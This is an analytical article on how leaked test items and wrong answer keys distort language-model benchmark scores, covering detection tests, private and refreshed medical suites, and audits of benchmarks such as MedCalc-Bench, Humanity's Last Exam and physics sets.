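| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
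|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code), share leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

The leaks are hard to dispute, since a model can't write out dozens of exact test questions by chance. The adjustment is much less reliable, because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question.

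ERNIE's results on GSM8K contradict that assumption. Its score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 when the leaked 80.1% of items count as wrong. Those 17.2 points all come from the other 19.9% of items, so the model got 17.2 / 19.9 = 86% of those right. If the leaked items are about as hard, it would have scored about 86% without the leak, and the leak added around 5 points, not 74. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives 97% on the remaining items, against a reported score of 98.6%. The calculation is useless for HumanEval, because only six of the 164 problems remain.

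The 86% may be too high, because an item counts as clean if the model didn't write it out in this test, even if the model trained on it. GSM8K's real figure could be well below 86%, though it is almost certainly far above 17%.

By the formula, the reported score is too high by *c* × *r* × (1 − *p*), and the Anti-Hack score is too low by *c* × *p*. If the leak corrects every answer the model would have got wrong (*r* = 1), the Anti-Hack score is closer to the truth than the reported score only when the model would have failed more than half of the leaked items without the leak. The Anti-Hack score is mainly useful for showing how much of a score depends on items that the model may have memorised.

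The adjustment also moves ERNIE from first place to last, and that result is uncertain for the same reason. ERNIE led by 5.2 points before the adjustment, which lowered its score by 16.6 points. Ignoring the other models' leaks, ERNIE would lose its lead only if, without the leak, it would have failed about a third or more of the leaked items it got right.

The Anti-Hack score can also be too high, because a model loses no points for a leaked question it no longer recites. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, two models that developers had fine-tuned on another model's reasoning showed almost no recall of a mathematics benchmark. An earlier study found that the base model of one of them could complete 54.6% of the same benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of each. The fine-tuned models may still have benefited from the leak.

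A developer has a better option than an outsider. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes deliberately adding some test items to the training data a known number of times to learn how memorisation shows up in that model. The developer can then estimate how many of the accidentally leaked items the model got right only because of the leak. The researchers checked their estimates against twin models that had never seen the items. The method works only if the developer plans it before training.

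The November paper also found signs of leaks in later training. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. In a separate comparison on 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on slightly changed versions of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be harder, so these drops don't measure inflation. Ruling that out would require testing a model known not to have trained on the tasks on both versions.

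### What sets the size of the gain

The number of copies of a test needed to raise a model's score depends on how much text the model has to reproduce. A faint memory can be enough to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question, but a written solution can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark, with worked solutions, into the pretraining text of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and rose sharply to the maximum at about 100. By then MATH made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's, far more than an accidental leak would.

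When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to zero or nearly zero. These models are too small to solve competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a capable model would gain on reworded problems.

Test questions seen late in training raise scores for longer than those seen early, but the effect can still fade a little. After Wang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the contaminated model's lead over the clean one shrank from 8.8 points to 5.0. They report that 7.1 points remained, but that figure compares the contaminated model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. In the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead shrank only from 7.4 points to 6.3.

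Wang and colleagues also put test questions into the reinforcement-learning data without solutions, so the model was told only whether its own answers were right. It averaged 39.7%, slightly below the 40.5% of a model that practised only on clean problems. In this experiment, worked solutions clearly raised the score more than questions alone. The round of reinforcement learning was short, though, and a longer one might have had an effect, which matters because developers now use far more of it.

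Training on the test questions can't raise a model's score much if the model already answers most of them correctly. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports what happened when models were deliberately trained on several benchmarks. With the milder of two training recipes, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.3 points on GSM8K, where it was already strong. It gained 53.8 points on RepliQA, whose questions are about invented documents, so the model couldn't have known the answers. Vicuna 7B, an older model that was weak at mathematics, gained 37.1 points on GSM8K with the same recipe.

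A leak therefore inflates the score most when it includes the hard items that builders add to separate the best models. Suppose 20% of a medical suite's items leak, and the model then correctly answers half of the leaked items it would otherwise have missed. The score rises by 1 point if the leaked items are routine ones that the model would otherwise get right 90% of the time, and by 8 points if they cover rare diseases and it would otherwise get them right 20% of the time.

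## How do you keep the questions out of training data and check that they stayed out?

A builder can keep questions out of training data by never publishing them, or by replacing them faster than developers can train on them. Checking whether this worked is harder, because outsiders can rarely search a company's training data. Tests that don't need this access can miss most of a leak, so prevention deserves more of the budget than detection.

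### Ways to prevent a leak, and what they cost

The builder keeps the questions and answers on its own computers and publishes only scores, so nobody can copy the items onto a revision site. The company that runs the model still receives every question during the test, so the builder needs a contract that forbids storing or training on the questions. If the model is downloadable, the builder can run the test on its own hardware instead.

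Some builders publish the questions and hide only the answers. The answers to the official test set of MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, are hidden, so researchers must submit their models' answers to a leaderboard for scoring. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used 1,000 questions from the validation set, because its answers are public. Hiding the test answers does little to prevent contamination if most researchers report scores on the validation set.

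**Newly written questions** can't be in the training data of existing models, but paying experts to write them is expensive. In *LiveClin*, a medical benchmark made from published case reports, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of turning 200 reports into exam questions. The table gives each method's cost per 100 reports.

| Who wrote the questions | Cost | Time | Questions that physicians accepted | Questions that were too easy |
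|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $4,534 | 189 hours | 92.5% | 38.5% |
| One language model | $35 | 8 minutes | 84.5% | 16.5% |
| One model writing, another criticising | $222 | 27 minutes | 93.0% | 5.5% |

A question counted as too easy if three weaker models all solved it. The savings shrink once physicians check the results. For the finished benchmark, 239 physicians spent 1,772 hours checking 1,869 sets of questions at $24 an hour. That comes to about $2,260 per 100 reports, ten times what the writing cost. Specialists in many countries would cost several times more.

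OpenAI's o3 wrote and criticised the LiveClin questions and was one of the two best models on the finished test. It may have had an advantage on questions that follow its own reasoning. A builder can avoid this uncertainty by writing the questions with a model that won't be tested.

A builder can write a question template with blanks for details such as a patient's age, weight and kidney function, and have a program fill in new numbers and calculate the right dose each time a model is tested. This produces as many items as needed, but only for tasks where a rule determines the answer. The program also needs limits so that it doesn't generate impossible patients. A thousand versions of one template still test one skill, so they should count as one type of task.

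A related method has a language model alter existing questions. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *LiveMedBench* that the underlying cases are no newer and that the model may add its own biases.

**Marker strings.** The builder puts a unique random string in every file of the suite and asks developers to drop any document that contains it. This takes little effort and mainly prevents accidental training on the suite. It works only if developers run the filter, and it misses questions that someone posts on a forum without the string. A base model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, so the builder can also use the string to check for leaks.

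LiveClin replaces all its cases every January and July. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model comes out six to eight months after its developer collects the training data, so most models released while an edition is current should not have seen its cases. Each replacement takes about 11 days and costs an estimated $53,500, including $45,000 for physicians' checks and $5,000 for running the models on the new cases.

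Scores from different editions aren't comparable, so the builder has to rerun older models on each new edition. If a company has withdrawn a model, its old score can't be compared with new ones. Replacing a third of the items at a time makes comparison easier because consecutive editions share most of their items, but the shared items must stay private for longer.

### How outsiders can check a private suite

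Outsiders can't tell whether a private suite has correct answers, represents the field or favours one company's models. Builders have dealt with this in different ways, all of which involve giving up some secrecy.

LiveClin has a public edition, with data and code, so anyone can read the cases its method produces. It also has a private leaderboard with new cases every month. The rankings of nine models were stable between the two, which is some evidence that no developer had trained on the public edition.

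Opoku and Banahene (2026) kept the items in *CleanScore* secret until every model had answered. They had fixed the method of analysis in writing beforehand, and they released the items with the results. Others can now repeat the whole analysis, but nobody can use those items again as unseen questions.

Scheduled replacement makes this approach practical for a permanent suite, because the builder can publish each edition with its answers when the next one starts. For the edition in use, a few outside experts can examine a random sample of its questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings.

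### Cases from after the training cutoff

A builder who can't keep items private can use material that appeared after a model's training cutoff. Every week, LiveMedBench collects discussions in which verified physicians gave advice, drawing on four online medical communities in English and Chinese. Language models turn each discussion into a case, discard it if medical sources contradict the advice, and convert the advice into a rubric.

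The set has 2,756 cases, all posted since January 2023. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for good advice that the physician didn't mention.

Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all the cases with its score on those posted after the model's cutoff, or after its release if the cutoff was unknown. The score was lower on the later cases for 32 of the 38 models. The largest fall was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2.

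These falls understate the difference between old and new cases, because the full set includes the new ones. If a share *s* of the cases is new to a model, then

score on all cases − score on new cases = (1 − *s*) × (score on old cases − score on new cases)

If half the cases were new to Kimi-K2, it did about 8 points worse on new cases than on old ones.

The 84% is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because the 38 models answered many of the same cases. If the cases from 2025 are harder than those from 2023, almost every model will do worse on them, whatever it trained on. The topics may also differ. LiveMedBench collects cases as they appear, so a batch from January probably has more winter infections than the full set.

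Answering new cases may also require new medical knowledge. To test this, Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
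| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

The sources offset all of Qwen3-14B's loss but only about a seventh of GPT-5.2's. Missing knowledge may therefore explain part of the decline. But the sources would probably have raised scores on older cases too, and the paper reports their effect only for January. They were also unusually helpful, because LiveMedBench keeps only cases in which such sources support the physician's advice.

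LiveClin found a larger fall after the cutoff. Each case follows a patient from the first visit to later treatment through three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and a model passes only if it gets every question right. The first edition has 1,407 cases from the first half of 2025, with 6,605 questions in total. The best of the 26 models, all since superseded, passed 35.7% of the cases. At an average of 4.7 questions per case, that corresponds to getting about 80% of individual questions right, since 0.80<sup>4.7</sup> ≈ 0.35.

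In a pilot study, GPT-5 passed 45.0% of older cases, but its pass rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its training cutoff. The difference is only about 4 points on individual questions, and the all-or-nothing rule magnifies it.

A change in the mix of diseases probably doesn't explain the fall in GPT-5's score. LiveClin's target is 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups, which keeps the broad mix stable. Clinicians also labelled each case as rare or common, and most models' scores on rare and common cases differed by less than five points. GPT-5 did better on the rare cases, so a shift towards rare diseases would have raised its score.

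Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for part of the fall. In the monthly private tests, all nine models gained 1.3 or 1.4 points in July 2025 and lost 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. The models hadn't changed, so the August cases were probably harder. (The changes are strangely uniform for models that scored anywhere from 9% to 36%, and it would be worth checking them against the raw answers.)

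A builder can measure how much the two batches of cases differ in difficulty by testing an older model that was trained on neither. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Cases from 2024 | Cases from 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, cutoff at the end of 2025 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Older model, cutoff at the end of 2023 | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

The older model's 4-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the 2026 cases are. The other 6 points are the newer model's advantage on cases from before its cutoff. Some of that advantage may be real knowledge, such as knowing about a drug approved in 2024. Physicians who answer both batches could replace the older model as the measure of difficulty, but LiveClin's physicians answered only cases from the current edition.

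This comparison needs many cases. With 300 in each batch, the margin of error on the 6 points could be as much as 10 points either way. Reducing it to 4 points could take about 2,000 per batch, though fewer are enough if the two models tend to fail the same cases.

### Answers that go out of date

Medical advice changes, so a test question's answer can become wrong after it is written. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against starting daily aspirin at 60 or older to prevent a first heart attack, although doctors had long recommended it to many such patients. With an answer key from before the change, a model that learned the old advice would score higher on this question than one that learned the new advice. Keeping a suite private for many years gives more of its answers time to go out of date.

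Outdated answer keys seem to be uncommon in exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 questions, and a second review confirmed only three as outdated. But 552 of the 612 were questions that every tested model got wrong or that the leading models disagreed on, so the audit would mostly have missed outdated answers that the models had also learned.

The physician in the Polish study reviewed 74 disputed answers, and in three cases the official answer contradicted current medical knowledge. Official answers are more likely to be wrong in disputed cases, so the error rate for the whole exam is probably lower.

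Outdated items are easy to find if the builder records the date and the guideline behind every answer. When a new edition of a guideline appears, an expert can review the items that cite it and correct or retire any that are outdated.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

Several tests look for signs of a leak using only a model's answers, not its training data. In question reconstruction, the model sees only the options of a multiple-choice item and has to write the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried this with 12 models on the 2,576 questions they had also used without options. A model then graded whether each attempt matched the original.

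The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the inflation. If a quarter of the questions leaked, and each leaked question has a 7.4-point better chance of a right answer, the total score is too high by

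0.25 × 7.4 ≈ 1.9 points

This estimate combines the rebuilding rate of the best models with the average gap for all 12 models. Qwen 3.7 Plus's own gap is 6.0 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's is 4.7, which gives estimates of 1.6 and 1.2 points for those two.

The true inflation could be higher than 1.9 points, because a model may remember the answer to a question it trained on without being able to write the question from its options. Such questions count as clean, which raises the clean group's score and narrows the gap.

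It could also be lower, even zero, because a model can sometimes infer a question it has never seen, as with the pair "gout" and "pseudogout". Easy questions are also easier to rebuild and to answer, which produces a gap even without a leak.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's own checks suggest that inference explains much of the result. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. But the instructions called for a minimal question without invented patient details, so few such details could have appeared.

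Another check compared different models on the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. Models that could rebuild a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't.

They also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest, both with and without naming the dataset. Naming the dataset made no difference to how closely the models reproduced the text. Almost none of the completions were near-copies (10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it).

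Reconstruction takes few resources, and Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend it for screening new questions before release. If several models can reconstruct a new question, its options reveal too much, and the builder should rewrite it.

### Picking out the original wording

In the quiz method, a model must pick out the original question from among altered versions. A model that trained on the question should choose correctly more often than expected from its general habits. Lasik and colleagues used the quiz on Polish final exams for doctors and dentists, with 200 questions from each of three years. The 2026 exam served as a control because it was too recent to be in the models' training data.

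| Model | 2026 exam (control) | 2020 exam | 2015 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 12.5–23.5% | 13.5–19.0% | 17.0–24.5% |
| PLLuM-12B | 18.0–20.0% | 10.4–26.5% | 13.5–19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5–18.0% | 18.5–19.0% | 17.5–18.0% |
| Meditron3-70B | 11.0–13.0% | 10.5–12.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.6–10.5% | 5.5–6.0% | 8.6–9.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7–9.5% | 3.3–12.0% | 6.6–15.5% |

The table shows the lowest and highest estimates of the share of contaminated questions. The estimates for the 2026 exam were about as high as those for the older exams, so the quiz reports roughly 5% to 24% contamination even when there should be none. Without the 2026 control, someone might have reported that a fifth of the exam had leaked into Bielik-11B's training data.

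The control is imperfect because parts of the 2026 exam may have been online for years. Lasik and colleagues note that questions on the doctors' exam recur from year to year, sometimes slightly reworded. Another limitation is that the quiz tests memory of the questions, while a leak mostly raises scores when the answers leak too.

The team searched the web for questions from the 2023 exam for doctors. A model grader found the same question on 169 of 194 pages and the correct answer on 36. Many of the pages without the answer were paid revision sites that hide it. For the specialist exams, no top search result had both a question and its answer.

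The models also did not do noticeably worse on recent English editions than on older ones, so accuracy by year gave no sign of a leak. The quiz, the web search and the yearly scores all suggest limited contamination, but none of them would detect a leak of a few percent of the questions.

### Rewording the questions

If a model has memorised a question's wording, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six older models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once in different words and once with key names replaced by descriptions.

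Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points with different words and by 7.0 points with descriptions. On law questions with descriptions, it fell by 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret these drops as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording.

The law result is weak evidence of that. It comes from about 17 questions, so each model lost an average of only three or four. Replacing a name with a description also makes a question harder, even for a model that has never seen it, because the model has to identify the case or statute before it can apply the law.

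Reddy M and Karmakar also argue that accuracy fell most in the subjects with the most questions online, but their own web search suggests otherwise. It found 18.1% of science and mathematics questions online and 12.7% of professional ones, which include law, yet accuracy fell more in law than in biology, mathematics and computer science. Average accuracy on the original questions should be the same whether calculated by model or by subject, but it is 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject, so the subject figures may overstate the falls by several points.

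Opoku and Banahene write two new versions of each public question, keeping its numbers, facts and answer, and compare a model's accuracy on the original and the new versions. To control for difficulty, they do the same with private questions that no model can have seen. The drop in accuracy on the private questions shows the effect of rewording alone, and any further drop on the public ones suggests that the model knows the published wording.

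They tested five open models this way on 200 school mathematics problems and 200 science questions. The models' advantage on the published wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none of the ten results was reliably different from zero. The control sets had only 40 to 60 questions, and one model's results on 40 of them were off by 8.8 points. Opoku and Banahene recommend using as many control questions as public ones.

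A rewording test can miss most of the effect of a leak. In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models on 100 test questions and their answers, in the original wording. Accuracy on that wording rose by 25 points more than on unleaked questions. On reworded versions that the models had never seen, it rose by 19 points. A rewording test compares the two wordings, so it would detect only the 6-point difference and miss 76% of the effect. The margin of error on that 76% runs from 50% to 113%, so the test could miss anywhere from half of the effect to all of it.

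The 19 points are inflation because the models gained them only on the leaked questions. The models had learned to solve those problems in any wording, but they had not become that much better at mathematics in general.

A 3-point advantage on a rewording test could therefore mean that the leak added much more than 3 points to the score. If the test misses half of the effect, the leak added 6 points. If it misses 76%, the leak added 3 / 0.24 = 12.5 points. These shares come from small models and mathematics problems, so they shouldn't be used to correct a medical score. They do show that finding no advantage on a rewording test is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the questions.

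Opoku and Banahene reworded the science questions but not their multiple-choice options, so a model that had memorised the text of the right option could still choose it. Anyone who rewords a medical exam question should reword the options as well.

Opoku and Banahene recommend a test by Oren and colleagues for proving that a model trained on a benchmark. It compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's items in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A model that never saw the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Builders can prepare for the test by randomizing the order of their items before publishing them.

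All of these tests can fail to detect a real leak, so a clean result never proves that a model hasn't seen the questions.

### A procedure for a new suite

A builder with 600 items could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Split the items at random.** Keep 300 private and publish the other 300, with a marker string in every file. Record when each item was written and which guideline its answer follows. Outsiders can inspect the public half to judge the quality of the whole suite.
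2. **Compare the two halves.** Because chance decided which items became public, the halves should be equally difficult. If a model trained after publication scores 81% on the public half and 74% on the private half, the best estimate of the inflation is 7 points. The margin of error is also about 7 points, so this check will detect only large leaks. Unlike a rewording test, it also picks up the gain that survives a change of wording.
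3. **Compare scores before and after the cutoff.** Add a batch of new items every six months. Give the old and new batches to the current model and to an older model that saw neither, and subtract the older model's fall from the current model's.
4. **Run one behavioural test.** Rewording is the best choice here, because the private half provides the control items. Rewrite 200 public and 200 private items, including their options. If accuracy falls by 9 points on the public items and by 3 on the private ones, the model probably knows the published wording, and the total inflation may be well above 6 points.
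5. **Replace items on a schedule.** Every six months, retire the oldest third of the private items, publish them with their answers, and replace them. Rerun the older models on the new edition, and recheck every answer whose guideline has changed.

The main score should come from the private items and those written after the model's cutoff. If the model scores higher on the public items, the builder should report the difference next to the main score. If none of the checks finds a leak, the builder can report no sign of one and state the smallest leak the checks could have detected.

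## What do wrong answer keys do to the score?

When the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the field loses points for correct answers. Wrong keys therefore usually deflate scores, and strong models lose the most points. Keeping questions private stops a model from memorising them, but it doesn't fix a wrong key.

### How many points a wrong key costs

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *b* the rate at which its answers match a wrong key. The score is

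*S* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

Suppose *e* = 10% of the keys are wrong, and a strong model gets *a* = 95% of the items with correct keys right and matches *b* = 5% of the wrong keys. Its score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5 = 86%. If the items with wrong keys are as hard as the others, its real accuracy is 95%, so the score is too low by *e*(*a* − *b*) = 9 points.

A weaker model loses less, because it would have missed more of those items even with correct keys and its wrong answers sometimes match the wrong keys. If it gets 60% of the correctly keyed items right and matches 15% of the wrong keys, it scores 55.5% and loses 4.5 points. The real gap of 35 points between the two models shrinks to 30.5.

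Wrong keys can change the ranking if one model matches them far more often than another, for instance because it trained on the published answers. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is 93% accurate on correctly keyed items and matches 40% of the wrong keys scores 87.7%, which is higher than a more accurate model that scores 86%.

MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical risk calculators, shows how large the loss can be. Its builders' scripts calculated the answers from patient data that GPT-4 had extracted. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes several kinds of mistake in these answers. GPT-4 apparently took a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different protein. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one value twice. Another item asked for a correction that applies only to high blood sugar, although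 the patient's was low.

In that audit, a Stanford team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the 1,047 test answers from the patient notes, without seeing the original answers. Five copies of the model worked on each item, and the team accepted a new answer if at least four of them matched it or came close. For 286 of the 887 items that received new answers, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, or the copies agreed that the score couldn't be calculated from the notes.

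A model that always gave the answer in the new key would therefore score only 68% against the original key. Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored close to that figure, between 62.5% and 69.4%. Their scores were 16 to 23 points higher against the new key.

The new key also contains errors. Physicians recomputed 50 of the most disputed answers and agreed with the new key on 37 and with the original on 10. If the new key is wrong on about a quarter of the disputed items, about 8% of the 887 answers are still wrong. This estimate is rough because the team chose the cases with the largest disagreements and only one physician checked each.

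### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Builders who want a hard test often keep only the questions that current models fail, much as OpenAI oversampled hard conversations for HealthBench Professional. This can keep questions with wrong answer keys along with the hard ones, because models can fail both.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. Models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions and 95% of the other 50. The builder keeps 190 sound questions and about 48 with wrong keys, so 20% of the final set has a wrong key. In general, the share of wrong keys among the kept items is

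*e* × *k* / *f*

where *k* is the share of wrong-key items that survive the filter and *f* is the share of all items that survive. Here that is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375 = 20%. Better models make the problem worse. If they failed only 5% of the sound questions, half of the kept items would have wrong keys.

Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a set of photographs that test whether a program can name what is in a picture. Two teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could count the wrong labels that passed a filter. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels. By the formula, the filter kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images and under 2% of the others.

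Only 11% of the surviving images were the kind a builder would want, meaning that they were correctly labelled, showed one kind of object, and every classifier named only things that weren't there. The exact figures won't carry over to medical questions, because photographs raise different disputes and ImageNet started with many wrong labels, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images.

Filtering a benchmark by model failure doesn't have to leave it with a high share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A also kept photographs that a classifier had got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones. When Guo had an annotator relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, the error rate was about 10%, no worse than in ImageNet as a whole. Anyone who filters by model failure should therefore have experts check every remaining item, because the filter removes mostly sound items.

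### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known text benchmark designed to defeat the leading models of its time, has 2,500 expert-written questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and some outside experts. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

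FutureHouse blamed the selection rule, but the formula suggests that the rule wasn't the only cause. If models failed only 20% of the sound questions that experts submitted, wrong keys in 8% of all submissions would be enough to produce a 29% wrong-key rate in the exam. If models failed 90% of the sound questions, about 28% of the submitted keys would have had to be wrong already. Weak checking probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

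The exact error rate in Humanity's Last Exam is disputed. Its developers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and found an error rate of 18%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised the exam, and models scored substantially higher on the corrected version.

### Experts regrade physics answers

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at six physics benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics). Physicists had told them that models were more useful in practice than the low scores suggested.

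For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model since superseded, failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. The students read each question with its official solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, then attributed the failure to a flawed question or key, to the grader, or to the model.

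| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Flawed question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of the 152 failures. Most of the grader errors came from software that compares formulas. On one PHYBench item, the software gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key was √6*P*/18, an equivalent expression.

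Some of the flawed items are impossible to answer. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the answer can't be determined, but the key is 33 nanoseconds. In an HLE-Physics item, the author's derivation was right until the last line, where an arithmetic error turned 2 − √2 into −√2.

### What excluding items does to the average

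GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 flawed questions from the original 202. They also replaced the rule-based graders on the other benchmarks, but nearly all of the rise on HLE-Physics comes from dropping the flawed questions.

A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If the model scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, its score on the remaining 116 would be 82%. Removing any 86 questions it failed would raise the score just as much, so the new score is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement that the 86 dropped questions were flawed.

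Two reviewers read 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics failures and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each dispute. If all 13 were the model's mistakes and their questions were put back in the set, the score would be about 71%.

Nobody reviewed the 104 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had answered correctly at least once, and some of those are probably flawed too. Experts did review every item in CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and similar materials, and found 30 flawed. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 36 of the 50 in at least one of four attempts, so reviewing only the 14 it failed would have missed at least 16 of the flawed questions.

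If the same share of the 104 unreviewed HLE-Physics questions were flawed, about 46 more would have to be removed. Assuming the model averaged 85% on those 46, its score on the rest would be about 75%. Neither adjustment brings the score close to 47.3%, so the original score was far too low even if 78.7% is somewhat too high.

The exclusions may also favour the model whose failures the reviewers examined. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% on HLE-Physics. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 3 points. The audit dropped a flawed question if GPT-5.6 Sol failed it and Claude Fable 5 passed, but kept it if the results were reversed. With only 116 questions, the 3-point lead could also be noise.

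Repairing items avoids much of this. On CMT-Benchmark, experts rewrote the question or the key for 29 of the flawed items and excluded only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on nearly the same questions with the same grader. This is the cleanest before-and-after comparison in the study, but a rewritten question that states a missing assumption may be a little easier.

The rise on CritPt is the hardest to interpret. Its official solutions are secret, so the experts solved 56 of its 70 research-level problems themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Graded against the experts' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56, before they had changed any of the questions, and 87.5% on the final 54. The experts could use AI tools if they verified the results, and this might have pulled their answers towards those a model would give. The two tests may also have given the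 model different tools. But Anthropic separately corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version, so the 32.3% was probably not a fair measure.

A builder who can't review every item should review all the failures and a random sample of the passes. Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 items and experts find that 30 of those items are flawed. They also check a random 80 of the 400 passes and find 4 flawed items, which suggests about 20 in all 400. The estimated total is then 50 flawed items, or 10% of the suite. Reviewing only the failures would have given an estimate of 6%.

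### A model audits medical answer keys

The audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal that found only three outdated medical keys also looked for other faults. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 of the 3,076 questions, in three groups that were mixed together so that it couldn't tell which group a question belonged to. It answered each question first, then rated the key. A second reviewer, also a model, had instructions to defend the key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 initial flags, 125 stood.

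| Group | Questions examined | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| Random sample of those all twelve solved | 60 | 0 | 0% |

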